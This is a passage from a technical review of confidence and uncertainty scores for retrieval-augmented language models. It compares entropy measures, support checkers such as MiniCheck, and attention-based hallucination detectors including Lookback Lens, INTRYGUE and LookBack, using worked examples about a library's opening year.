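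The main analysis compares answers with the reference answer rather than with the document, so "same answer, document contradicts it" means the same wrong answer twice. That is reasonable when the model has the right document, but a retriever may return a page that neither supports nor contradicts the answer. Soudani and colleagues also ran a version that needs no reference answers, so the conditions can be applied to new questions. It uses a language-inference model, which classifies whether one text implies or contradicts another. The results were similar, although this version counted neutral documents as supporting.

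### Uncertainty often falls with an irrelevant document

The table shows average predictive entropy, estimated here as the average negative log-probability of the ten answers.

| Model | Questions | No document | Irrelevant document | Contriever's document | Right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat | PopQA | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| | NQ-open | 1.98 | 1.92 | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| | TriviaQA | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
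| Mistral | PopQA | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| | NQ-open | 1.98 | 1.28 | 1.46 | 1.32 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

On PopQA, an irrelevant document made both models more certain. For Mistral on NQ-open, a random document even lowered entropy slightly more than the right one did. Soudani and colleagues conclude that adding any context lowers uncertainty, but their own figures for TriviaQA show the opposite, and the small drop in uncertainty for Llama2-chat on NQ-open was not statistically significant.

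The comparison with no document has another problem: only the prompt with a document includes an instruction to answer in at most ten tokens. Shorter answers leave less room for variation, so some of the fall in entropy may come from the length limit rather than the document. Comparing an irrelevant document with the right one avoids this, since both use the same prompt. On PopQA with Llama2-chat, predictive entropy is 1.11 with the irrelevant document and 0.34 with the right one, so it varies substantially with what the document contains.

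On PopQA questions where Llama2-chat kept its answer, the irrelevant document raised predictive entropy slightly, from 0.897 to 0.909. The fall in the average over all questions must therefore come from questions where the answer changed.

One possible reason is that the model started refusing to answer. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, gave Gemma3-27B random documents along with TriviaQA questions that it could answer unaided. The instruction-tuned version declined to answer 97.6% of them, while the base version, which hasn't been trained to follow users' requests, still got 89.4% right. A model that declines all ten times produces ten similar responses, so its entropy is low even though it has given no answer. This explanation is a guess for the earlier experiment, where refusals may have been rarer because the prompt explicitly allowed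 the models to use what they remembered.

### Which conditions fail

Soudani and colleagues find that none of the seven scores fully meets the conditions for a contradicted answer, a right answer that becomes wrong, or an unrelated document. The averages below are for semantic entropy on PopQA, with Llama2-chat and documents retrieved by Contriever. The paper averages negative logarithms over the groups of answers, so its values are higher than the usual formula allows.

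| Situation | Without document | With document | Should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | 3.79 | 3.16 | fall |
| Same wrong answer | 4.10 | 3.38 | rise |
| Wrong answer becomes right | 5.09 | 3.01 | fall |
| Right answer becomes wrong | 4.19 | 3.41 | rise |

Semantic entropy fell in all four situations, but in the column with documents, the two values for wrong answers are still higher than the two for right answers. The score therefore still partly separates right answers from wrong ones, even though it fails two conditions. A system that always retrieves a document could use the score, provided nobody judges its values by what was normal without documents.

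There are exceptions here too. On TriviaQA, predictive entropy correctly rose from 0.89 to 1.36 when a document retrieved by Contriever changed Llama2-chat's answer from right to wrong.

The pass/fail results for unrelated documents are harder to interpret. With Llama2-chat, most scores failed because uncertainty rose when the answer stayed the same. With Mistral on PopQA, every score passed, but only because no change reached statistical significance. One score, which measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning, rose from 0.059 to 0.362 when it should have stayed about the same. It might have failed a test with more unchanged answers.

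### A repair that needs an outside checker

Soudani and colleagues then tried to correct the scores. Let $r_1$ be the answer without the document $c$ and $r_2$ the answer with it. The correction multiplies the uncertainty $U$ by a factor that depends on how similar the two answers are, $E(r_1,r_2)$, and on how well the document supports each of them, $R(c,q,r)$, where $q$ is the question:

$$U_{\text{corrected}} = \bigl(k_4 - k_1E(r_1,r_2) - k_2R(c,q,r_1) - k_3R(c,q,r_2)\bigr)\,U$$

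One way to measure support is MiniCheck, a separate model trained to check statements against a document. With MiniCheck, the constants $k_1$ to $k_4$ came out as 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20. If the answer stays the same, the factor is $1.20-1.00=0.20$ when the document fully supports it and 1.15 when the document doesn't support it at all. Two answers with equal raw uncertainty can therefore have adjusted uncertainties that differ almost sixfold, mostly because of MiniCheck's score for the final answer.

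Another version uses the model's own probabilities. At each token of the answer, it measures how much the model's predictions with and without the document differ. Support is the share of tokens for which the difference is large. This source-removal test needs no second model. The table compares the versions for semantic entropy on NQ-open, again with Llama2-chat and Contriever's documents. The four middle columns give the percentage of questions where the score moved in the right direction, and AUROC is also a percentage.

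| Measure of support | Same right answer | Same wrong answer | Wrong becomes right | Right becomes wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | 77.35 | 33.75 | 91.53 | 36.05 | 67.49 |
| Model with and without document | 77.02 | 25.76 | 89.47 | 40.31 | 67.09 |
| Language-inference model | 79.61 | 40.49 | 86.72 | 50.00 | 69.77 |
| MiniCheck | 88.02 | 32.52 | 91.53 | 46.90 | 75.88 |

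MiniCheck raised the AUROC by more than eight points, while the model's own contrast barely changed it. The contrast improved the other three scores in this comparison, for example raising the AUROC of predictive entropy from 64.87 to 65.38, but MiniCheck improved all three more.

A change in the model's probabilities is weak evidence that a document supports the answer. If the model already gave a high probability to the stadium being Old Trafford, a document that confirms it may change that probability very little, so a well-supported answer looks unsupported. A document can also change the probabilities a lot by making the model's predictions less reliable, without supporting the answer. MiniCheck avoids both problems because it compares the answer directly with the document's text.

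Soudani and colleagues say that AUROC improves as more questions satisfy the conditions, but the table only partly supports this. MiniCheck gave the best AUROC but slightly worsened the result for repeated wrong answers, and the language-inference model did better than MiniCheck in both situations where uncertainty should rise. It seems more likely that AUROC improved because the checker added information that the uncertainty score lacked.

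Repeated wrong answers remain a problem because the constants limit their factor to about 1.15. On PopQA, their semantic entropy averaged 3.38 with the document. Multiplying that by 1.15 gives 3.89, which is still below the 4.10 without the document.

MiniCheck did not help in every case. With Mistral on TriviaQA, it lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy from 78.83 to 77.65. The comparison also omits MiniCheck's verdict alone, so it doesn't show how much the model's own uncertainty still contributes. Adding MiniCheck also brings back a second trained model, which confidence scores were supposed to make unnecessary.

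### Newer models and stated confidence

Models show the same kind of overconfidence when asked how sure they are. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions from retrieved passages and give their confidence as a percentage. They measured expected calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands by stated confidence, then averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers. Averaged over four question sets, the error was above 0.4 for every combination of model and retriever, so stated confidence differed from accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on average. The error varied a lot between question sets, and was between 0.17 and 0.27 on StrategyQA, whose questions have yes-or-no answers.

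To find out why, Liu and colleagues added two passages written by another model to one that contained the right answer. When the added passages contradicted the right one, average confidence stayed about the same but calibration got much worse. When they were irrelevant, average confidence went up. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC fell by 9.1% with contradictory passages and by 8.6% with irrelevant ones. The useful passage was still there, so the rise in confidence came from the extra text rather than from better evidence.

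Yeh and Li tested larger and newer models, including Llama 4 and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3. On questions that the models could answer unaided, a relevant document significantly raised the log-likelihood of their responses. So when a document confirms an answer the model could already give, confidence rises, as the condition for a supported answer requires.

They also found that relevant documents hardly moved the model's last internal state before it began to answer. They read this as a sign that such documents mostly confirm existing knowledge and often have too little influence on hard questions, defined as those a model gets wrong without documents. But Gemma3-27B answered 65.2% of the hard TriviaQA questions correctly once it had a relevant document. A small movement was evidently enough to correct most of these answers, so its size is a poor guide to whether the model used the document.

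### Is the aim a faithful answer or a true one?

Liu and colleagues propose their own rules for how confidence should behave, and one of them conflicts with the stadium conditions. When any retrieved passage contradicts the truth, they want the model to rely on what it knows and report the confidence it would have had without any passages. Soudani and colleagues want uncertainty to rise when the document contradicts the answer. If a model remembers 1931 and the leaflet says 1913, its confidence should stay the same under Liu and colleagues' rule but fall under Soudani and colleagues' rule.

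The disagreement comes from different assumptions about the document. If the leaflet is reliable, a contradiction is good evidence that the answer is wrong. If the leaflet might be false, the contradiction could equally be evidence that the leaflet is wrong. Liu and colleagues trained models on about 2,000 examples in which the model judges how useful the passages are before answering. They report that calibration error fell by 10.9% on the question set used for training and 8.0% on others. As with MiniCheck, the improvement came from adding an explicit judgement about the documents.

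In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask whether the documents contain enough information to answer the question. This depends only on the question and the documents, so a system can check it before the model writes anything. The check helps separate failures of retrieval from failures to use the retrieved information. But it can't distinguish between two answers to the same question, because the documents are the same for both.

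FRANQ deals with the difference between faithfulness and truth more directly. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation*. The method first estimates whether a claim is faithful to the documents, then estimates its truth differently in the two cases and combines the results:

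$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{faithful})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{faithful}) + P(\text{unfaithful})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{unfaithful})$$

Suppose a model says the library opened in 1931, but the leaflet says 1913. We'll use invented numbers and give the claim a 5% chance of being faithful to the leaflet. Faithful claims of this kind are true 90% of the time, and an unfaithful one has a 70% chance of being true based on the model's own knowledge. The probability that the claim is true is then $0.05\times0.90+0.95\times0.70=0.71$. A faithfulness check alone would have scored it 0.05 and rejected an answer that is probably correct.

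For a summary of the leaflet, though, the relevant number is 0.05. A source-aware score in the sense of LookBack is closer to the first factor in the formula than to the final probability. If the leaflet were wrong, a high score would be little evidence that the answer is true.

### Ranking answers is different from deciding when to trust one

These results concern confidence across different questions, whereas LookBack's image-removal test ranked 25 answers to the same question. This difference greatly affects what a repair has to do.

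Let $C(x,y)$ be the model's confidence in answer $y$ to question $x$, and suppose that adding a document raises it by some amount $b$. Three cases are possible:

- If $b$ is the same for all questions and answers, every ranking stays the same, and so does the AUROC. The only thing that breaks is a fixed cut-off, such as "answer only if confidence is above this level", that someone chose without documents.
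- If $b$ varies between questions for reasons unrelated to whether the document helps, the AUROC across questions tends to fall as well. The best answer to each question is still the same.
- If $b$ differs between answers to one question, Best-of-N selection can change.

Two of the earlier library answers were "1931", with an average log-probability of −0.36, and "1913", with −0.14. If adding a bus timetable to the prompt raised both scores by 0.10, to −0.26 and −0.04, best-of-N selection would still pick 1913. But a system that answers only when the best score is above −0.10 would go from giving no answer to giving the wrong year.

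Soudani and colleagues tested entropy scores that give one number per question, so their results can't show whether documents affect the choice between answers. LookBack's removal test shows only whether the order of answers changed, not whether the overall level of confidence did. A general rise in confidence with documents is a reason to reset cut-offs or check the documents, but not by itself a reason to change how answers are ranked.

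*Reasoning or Fluency?* tests confidence scores for ranking answers, though without any documents. It had three models write ten worked solutions to each maths, science or logic problem, then disrupted the solutions before scoring them. Picking solutions by self-certainty gave an average accuracy of 58.6% when they were intact and 57.3% when their sentences were shuffled. Using a much smaller model to compute the scores gave 56.2%. The paper concludes that these scores mostly measure fluency and familiar patterns, rather than whether the steps follow from one another.

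A small fall in accuracy doesn't prove that conclusion, though it is plausible. If nearly all ten solutions to a problem are right, any way of choosing among them will do well. The source-swap test in the LookBack paper was more informative because it measured how much of the gain over a random pick disappeared.

The paper also tested an obvious remedy, meant to keep only the part of confidence that came from the context. It scored each step without the question or the earlier steps, then subtracted half of that score from the normal one. The text describes this as an improvement, but in the current version's table it performs worse than plain self-certainty on all five undisturbed benchmarks. It would be just as natural to subtract confidence measured without the source when scoring answers based on documents, but this result is a reason not to assume that would work.

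Documents may help ordinary confidence rank answers more than images do. A leaflet that includes "1913" contains the tokens of one candidate answer, so it will probably raise the score of "1913" more than that of "1931". The hard questions that Gemma3-27B got right with a relevant document are further evidence of this, since the document must have changed which answer the model preferred. But in Best-of-N selection, the model already has the document when it generates the candidates. Many of them may agree with the document, and the score then has to rank them by their remaining differences.

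A test that keeps the candidate answers fixed and replaces only the document, like the source-swap test for images, could settle this question. Soudani and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Yeh and Li all changed the document before the model answered, so the answers could change along with the scores.

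## Can attention to retrieved documents be turned into a score?

Methods that check a model's words against its attention to the source predate LookBack and were first applied to text. The earliest one covered here, from 2019, already included a token score very similar to LookBack's.

### Excusing the words that need no source

In *Sticking to the Facts*, Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019) wanted models to describe a table without adding anything to it. Their main dataset, WikiBio, pairs the fact boxes of Wikipedia biographies with the first sentences of the articles. One box gave Frank Lino's date and place of birth and the caption "FBI surveillance photo". A standard model wrote that he was a criminal defence attorney, but he belonged to a crime family. Tian and colleagues suspected that a model produces such phrases when it writes a content word because it sounds fluent, without attending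 to the table.

They gave each word a confidence score:

$$C_t = R_t + (1-R_t)\,P_B(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

$R_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the table contributes to the word. $P_B$ is the word's probability under a separate "base" language model that never sees the table. A word scores well if either number is high, as in this example with invented values.

| Word | $R_t$ | $P_B$ | $C_t$ |
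|---|---|---|---|
| born | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Brooklyn | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| attorney | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

The model draws equally little on the table when it writes "born" and "attorney". The score penalizes only "attorney", because the base model could have predicted "born" in any biography.

If the base model were an ordinary language model, too many words would be treated as not needing support from the table. If the only Walter in the training data is a pilot, the model may learn "Walter is a pilot" as a stock phrase and give "pilot" a high probability. Tian and colleagues therefore partly replaced earlier words in the base model's input with a neutral placeholder. The more a word had drawn on the table, the more they replaced it, so the base model learned sentence templates instead of facts.

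LookBack has no such second model, so the weighting that correctly gives little weight to "born" can also give almost none to an invented "attorney". The 2019 method would have kept "attorney" in the average and given it a low score.

$R_t$ also isn't a share of attention weights. In this older kind of network, a vector $a_t$ brings in information from the table, and the model adds it to a vector $h_t$ that summarises the words written so far:

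$$R_t = \frac{\lVert a_t\rVert}{\tfrac12\bigl(\lVert a_t\rVert+\lVert h_t\rVert+\lVert a_t+h_t\rVert\bigr)}$$

If the two vectors point the same way, $R_t$ is the length of $a_t$ divided by the sum of the two lengths. Tian and colleagues changed the network so that $h_t$ no longer received table information directly. Current language models have no such separation. Once they have read a document, the stored states at later positions may already contain its information, so attention to the document measures its influence less completely.

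The confidence score had two uses. In training, it helped the model skip words that the table didn't support, which mattered because 62% of WikiBio's reference sentences diverge from their tables. During writing, it re-ranked the possible next words:

$$\hat P(y_t) \propto P(y_t)\cdot C_t(y_t)^{\kappa}$$

The model learned a $\kappa$ of about 0.65. In logarithms, the expression is $\log P + \kappa\log C_t$, up to a normalising constant, so it has the same form as LookBack's token score with $C_t$ in place of source attention. The method also worked during generation, an extension that Cho and colleagues left for later.

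Human raters judged 500 sentences from each system. Adding the method to a network that could copy words from the table raised the share of faithful sentences from 79.6% to 86.8%. The average sentence also shrank from 19.1 to 17.0 words and covered slightly less of the table. For example, one version's sentence about Lino ended after saying he "is an American".

Most of the improvement seems to have come from training. Re-ranking alone raised an automatic measure of precision from 77.59 to 78.25, and the whole method, which adds training, raised it to 79.52. Someone scoring the answers of a finished model can use only the re-ranking.

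### Lookback Lens

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, applied a similar idea to large language models, using attention weights alone. At each step and for each head, they compared the average weight on a token of the prompt with the average weight on a token of the answer so far:

$$LR_t^{(\ell,h)} = \frac{\bar a_t^{(\ell,h)}(\text{context})}{\bar a_t^{(\ell,h)}(\text{context})+\bar a_t^{(\ell,h)}(\text{answer})}$$

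A ratio of 0.5 means that the head gives a typical prompt token as much weight as a typical answer token. Llama-2-7B-chat has 1,024 heads, so each step produces 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratios over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression to predict whether that stretch was faithful to the prompt. Unlike LookBack, Lookback Lens needs labelled examples and does not use token probabilities.

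GPT-4o produced the labels by marking unsupported stretches in 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with supporting documents. When the boundaries of each stretch were known in advance, a classifier trained on the answers reached an AUROC of 0.853 on the summaries, and one trained on the summaries reached 0.820 on the answers. Classifiers that used the model's internal states did about as well, at 0.836 and 0.847 for the best layer.

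The difference was larger when the classifier had to judge arbitrary windows of eight tokens. Lookback Lens scored about 0.66 on the task it hadn't seen, against 0.56 to 0.59 for the internal-state classifiers. On the task used for training, though, the internal-state classifiers did better, at 0.95 to 0.97 against 0.85 to 0.87. The attention ratios seem to carry less information, but more of that information remains useful on a new task.

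Chuang and colleagues then used the classifier for Best-of-N selection on short pieces of text. The model wrote eight candidate continuations of eight tokens each, the classifier picked one, and the process repeated until the answer was complete. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with classifiers trained only on news summaries except where noted.

| Method | XSum summaries | Natural Questions |
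|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| Internal-state classifiers | 47.5–48.9 | 73.0–73.9 |
| Lookback Lens | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Text-comparison model trained on 731,000 examples | 59.0 | 74.2 |

The XSum result is impressive for a classifier with so little training data. Sampling several continuations can't alone explain it, because the internal-state classifiers chose from samples in the same way and gained nothing. On Natural Questions, however, the internal-state classifiers achieved most of the same gain. The comparison also lacks a baseline that picks continuations at random or by probability, so it doesn't show how much attention adds beyond the model's ordinary confidence. GPT-4o supplied the training labels and also judged the XSum summaries, although its judgments matched human ones 97% of the time in a small check.

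### Moving a detector to another model

A classifier trained on one model's heads doesn't obviously apply to another model. Chuang and colleagues transferred theirs from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B by running both models on the same text and fitting a regression that predicted the smaller model's 1,024 ratios from the larger model's 1,600. On Natural Questions, with known boundaries, the transferred classifier reached an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.933 for one trained on the larger model. When used to select continuations for XSum, it gained 3.2 points rather than 9.6.

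*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) shows why transfer is difficult. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but for the same unsupported token, the ratios of heads in matching positions had a correlation of only 0.04. The head in position 13 of layer 30 had nearly the highest ratio in one model and nearly the lowest in the other. There is no reason for the same kind of head to occupy the same position in both models.

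LEMON is a trained network that takes attention and token probabilities as input, and its output doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on five language models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been the test model. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries with the unsupported parts marked. The average AUROC for individual tokens was 0.694 for the better version of LEMON, 0.598 for token probability and 0.515 for Lookback Lens. Matching heads between models first raised Lookback Lens to 0.571, still below token probability.

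This contradiction is smaller than it looks. Chuang and colleagues moved between two models of one family, and their AUROC was only 0.588 to 0.624 when the transferred classifier had to judge arbitrary windows. Still, anyone using Lookback Lens on a new model should expect to label new examples. LookBack avoids the problem by averaging over all heads, which makes their order irrelevant but also prevents it from giving more weight to the useful ones.

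### Heads that copy

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, instead choose heads by their function. They use induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier text. If the leaflet contains "opened in 1913" and the answer has reached "opened in", an induction head attends to "1913" and makes it more likely to come next. To find these heads without labels, the researchers fed the model a random sequence of tokens twice and checked which heads attended, at each token in the second copy, to the token that had followed it in the first.

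As expected, copying on balance makes the model more certain. Kuleshova and colleagues tested this on correctly answered questions from CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages, by replacing the output of the five strongest induction heads with its average value. This lowered the probability of the right answer and raised entropy more than doing the same to five random heads.

An opposite effect comes from what researchers call entropy neurons in the last layer, which have a large output that favours no particular token. The model rescales its internal state before computing probabilities, so this output shrinks the differences between the tokens' scores. If two tokens have raw scores of 4 and 2, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Halving the scores changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27 and raises the entropy from 0.37 to 0.58.

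Disabling the induction heads reduced the activity of these neurons in all three models tested, and disabling the neurons lowered entropy. So induction heads raise a model's confidence but also activate neurons that lower it. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that this is why some answers copied correctly from a document still have high entropy. This is the opposite of the failure in which an irrelevant document raises a model's confidence.

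The mechanism seems real, but its importance is less certain. Removing the induction heads raised entropy overall, so the mechanism is weaker than the effect it opposes. Kuleshova and colleagues didn't test whether entropy would detect errors better without the entropy neurons, which would have been the most direct check.

Their score, INTRYGUE, lowers the entropy of an answer when the induction heads are active. It measures activity through a "sink rate", the largest average weight that the answer's tokens give to any one position. A head that copies moves from token to token, whereas an idle head tends to leave its attention on one unimportant token. Suppose an answer has ten tokens. A copying head that gives 0.9 to a different position each time has a sink rate of about 0.09, while an idle head that always gives 0.9 to the same line break has a sink rate of 0.9. The formula is

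$$\text{INTRYGUE} = f(s_1,\dots,s_k)\cdot g(e_1,\dots,e_n)$$

where $s_i$ is the sink rate of the $i$-th strongest induction head and $e_t$ is the entropy at token $t$. A high value suggests that the answer is unfaithful. With an entropy of 1.2, the two heads above would give 0.11 and 1.08. For long answers, $f$ takes the lowest sink rate and $g$ the highest entropy. For short ones, both take the average.

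Kuleshova and colleagues compared INTRYGUE with 15 other methods on six Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 4 to 13 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC of INTRYGUE's long-answer version on two parts of RAGTruth.

| Task | Model | Average entropy | Highest entropy | Lookback Lens | INTRYGUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (MS MARCO) | Mistral-7B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
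| | Llama-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| | Llama-2-13B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | Mistral-7B | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| | Llama-2-13B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

INTRYGUE did much better than entropy on the questions. Its advantage on the summaries was smaller and less certain, since some of those figures have a standard deviation of 0.08 or 0.09 across random splits of the data. Lookback Lens did well on the questions but was close to chance on the summaries, even though Kuleshova and colleagues trained it for this comparison.

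On CoQA, where the typical answer is two to five words long, INTRYGUE performed about as well as average entropy. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, both scored 0.81. Many of these answers require a little reasoning rather than copying. On yes-or-no answers, that model's false-alarm rate was 43% with INTRYGUE, compared with 31% with average entropy, because a correct "yes" may not appear in the passage.

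The most useful evidence on LookBack's proposal comes from testing its two parts separately. On the MS MARCO questions, the lowest sink rate alone scored 0.73, 0.70 and 0.72 on the three models, not far below the full score. On CoQA with Qwen3-8B, the sink rate alone scored 0.57, the highest entropy alone scored 0.73, and their product scored 0.77. The product beat both parts in all six reported combinations of model and task, so attention and uncertainty seem to complement each other, though how much each contributes depends on the task.

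But INTRYGUE does not use the document's location, so an induction head could be copying from the question, the instructions or earlier sentences of the answer, and the sink rate would be just as low. Kuleshova and colleagues also warn that the score measures faithfulness rather than truth, so a misprint copied from the leaflet would get low uncertainty.

### LookBack's formula for a document

LookBack does specify the source. Let $D_t$ be source attention calculated as before, but over the positions of the document's tokens instead of the image's. The score of an answer is then

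$$S = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t^{\lambda}\,\bigl(\log p_t+\alpha\log D_t\bigr)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t^{\lambda}}$$

Only the set of positions has changed, so this score would take very little work to implement. A brief search in October 2026 found no direct test of it on documents, but one may exist.

The closest evidence published since LookBack comes from LEMON, a detector by Bar-Shalom and colleagues. Its better version had an average AUROC of 0.656 without token probabilities and 0.694 with them. A version that used probabilities but no attention scored 0.645. These results support combining attention with token probabilities, but LEMON is a trained detector that uses attention between all tokens. It was also tested on finding unsupported tokens across many answers rather than on choosing among answers to one question.

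The formula also doesn't account for some differences between documents and images. Copied words already raise the token probabilities, so the attention term may add less. Kuleshova and colleagues also found that idle heads often attend to punctuation or line breaks, not only to the start of the prompt. If such a token is inside the document, LookBack counts an idle head as using the source. In their data, high sink rates went with unfaithful answers, so this part of $D_t$ could make unfaithful answers appear to draw more on the source.

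A token can also depend on a document without attending to it. In "the library opened in 1913, a year before the war", the last phrase depends on the leaflet, but the model can work it out from the "1913" that it has just written. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, deal with this by tracking the document's influence as it passes through earlier tokens of the answer. They also smooth the scores of neighbouring tokens, because unsupported material tends to come in continuous stretches. They report that both steps improved detection on two benchmarks and three models. LookBack's formula has neither, and would mark down "a year before the war" for looking at the wrong text. (Whether attention shows dependence at all is a separate question.)

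### Long and short sources

LLaVA-1.5-7B uses the same number of tokens for every image, but a retrieved source could be a sentence or a whole report. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a context of 2,200 tokens, a 2,000-token document gets 0.91 of the total and a 20-token passage gets 0.009. Lookback Lens compares average attention per token, so its ratio would be 0.5 for both if it were applied to the source alone. The table also shows the results for a head that gives each source token twice as much weight as each token outside the source.

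| | 2,000-token document | 20-token passage |
|---|---|---|
| Share, even attention | 0.909 | 0.009 |
| Share, double weight on the source | 0.952 | 0.018 |
| Increase in log share | 0.047 | 0.684 |
| Per-token ratio, even attention | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Per-token ratio, double weight on the source | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The hundredfold difference between the shares matters less for Best-of-N selection than for a fixed cut-off, because all the candidates have the same document. If a shorter source multiplied every $D_t$ by a constant $c$, the factor $c^{\lambda}$ would cancel out of the weights, and every candidate's score would shift by $\alpha\log c$. Like a uniform rise in confidence, this shift would leave their ranking unchanged and affect only a fixed cut-off. With $\alpha=0.25$, going from the long document to the short passage lowers the score by 1.15, equivalent to making every token in the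 answer about 3.2 times less probable.

The third row of the table is a problem even for ranking. Because a share can't exceed 1, extra attention to a long document barely changes its share. The same doubling of attention changes the log share about 15 times as much for the short passage as for the long document. An $\alpha$ tuned on short passages would therefore have almost no effect on long documents, while one tuned on long documents could make attention far outweigh probability on short passages.

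Using the per-token ratio would solve this only if attention were spread out. Suppose a step gives 0.3 of its attention to one relevant sentence of 20 tokens and 0.1 to the 100 tokens the model has already written. If the sentence is the whole source, the ratio is 0.94. If the sentence is part of a 2,000-token document and the rest gets no attention, the ratio drops to 0.13, although the model uses the sentence just as much. LookBack's share is 0.3 in both cases. The share therefore suits heads that focus on a few tokens, as induction heads do, and the ratio suits heads that spread their attention widely.

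One possible compromise is to standardise $\log D_t$ across the candidate answers to each question. This would put the attention term on a similar scale for long and short sources without assuming anything about how attention is distributed, but it would amplify noise when all the candidates attend to the document about equally.

### Which heads to count

LookBack weights every head equally, which Chuang and colleagues found is probably wrong for text. More attention to the prompt made an answer more likely to be faithful for some heads and less likely for others. They suggest that the second group may keep an answer consistent with itself, which requires attending to the answer. If a head in the first group moves 0.1 of its attention towards the document and a head in the second moves 0.1 away, both changes suggest a faithful answer, but they cancel out in LookBack's average.

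A handful of heads wasn't enough either. When Chuang and colleagues trained on questions and tested on summaries, the ten heads with the largest weights gave an AUROC of 0.712, a hundred gave 0.828, and all 1,024 gave 0.853. A hundred heads of the first kind only gave 0.754.

*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) describes another way to select heads. It compares the distribution of each head's ratio in positive and negative training examples and keeps the heads whose distributions differ most. Like the weights in Lookback Lens, this selection requires labelled data, and the lack of correlation between Llama and Mistral suggests that it would need repeating for every model.

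The repeated-sequence test for induction heads takes much less work. Kuleshova and colleagues also found that performance hardly changed as they varied the number of heads from one to ten. A natural variant of LookBack would average $D_t$ over only the strongest induction heads. This would still need no labels and would exclude many heads that have nothing to do with copying. It would probably work best for names, dates and quotations, and badly for yes-or-no answers and loose paraphrases.

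### Which passage to designate

Retrieval usually returns several passages, which may disagree. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) adapts the ratio from Lookback Lens to give each passage a separate value, excluding the system prompt and the question. A small trained classifier then uses these values to predict hallucinations. LookBack has no classifier to sort the passages, so someone must choose beforehand which ones count as the source.

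The choice can reverse the result. Suppose the search finds both the misprinted leaflet, which gives the year as 1913, and a council record, which gives it as 1931. In the earlier library example, the most confident answer for each year has an average log-probability of −0.14 for 1913 and −0.34 for 1931. Suppose also that each answer has 0.30 of its attention on the passage with the same year and 0.05 on the other, and that $\alpha$ is 0.25.

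| Designated source | Score of "1913" | Score of "1931" |
|---|---|---|
| Both passages | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Leaflet | −0.44 | −1.09 |
| Council record | −0.89 | −0.64 |

When both passages are designated as sources, the answers have equal source attention, so the more confident one scores higher. The score shows that each answer used something the search returned, but not whether it used the right passage. If the search returned an irrelevant document, such as a bus timetable, an answer that attended closely to it would still get full credit for using a source.

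Taking the highest share for any single passage wouldn't help, because it is 0.30 for both answers. It would also penalise a good summary that draws on several passages. A system that prompts the model to cite its sources could designate the passage each answer cites. That would catch an answer that cites the council record without attending to it, but "1913" with a citation to the leaflet would still win. To prefer 1931, the system needs evidence that the council record is more reliable, which attention weights can't provide.

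## Does attention to a source show that the answer depends on it?

An answer depends on a source only if a different source would have changed the answer, or at least its probability. LookBack rewards attention to the source, on the assumption that a step which attends to something has probably used it. But attention weights come from one run with one source, so they can't show what would have happened with another.

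### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights are a poor guide to why a network gave its output. They tested small recurrent networks with a single attention layer on tasks such as classifying film reviews. The words with large attention weights were often not the ones that affected the output most. They also kept a trained network fixed and usually found very different attention weights that barely changed its output. For example, the network might still call a review negative with most of the attention on "was" instead of "waste".

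Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argued in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this search had too much freedom because it picked new attention weights separately for each text, ignoring that a network learns to compute them along with everything else. They trained whole networks to imitate the original outputs with different attention weights. A simpler model did worse when it had to use those weights than when it used the original ones. They also pointed out that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

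Both papers studied networks with one set of attention weights per text, whereas LookBack averages over hundreds of heads in dozens of layers, so the dispute doesn't settle whether LookBack works. But the basic method of changing something to see whether it affects the output still applies.

### Sinks, and the step that chooses the answer

An attention head multiplies a vector from each earlier position by that position's attention weight and passes on the sum. A position with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.02 contributes a vector of length 0.018. A position with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 1 contributes one of length 0.1, which is more than five times as long, although the position gets only a ninth of the attention.

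Such cases are common because a head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant to it. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that many heads put much of their weight on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. They called these tokens attention sinks. The model performed about as well when line breaks replaced them.

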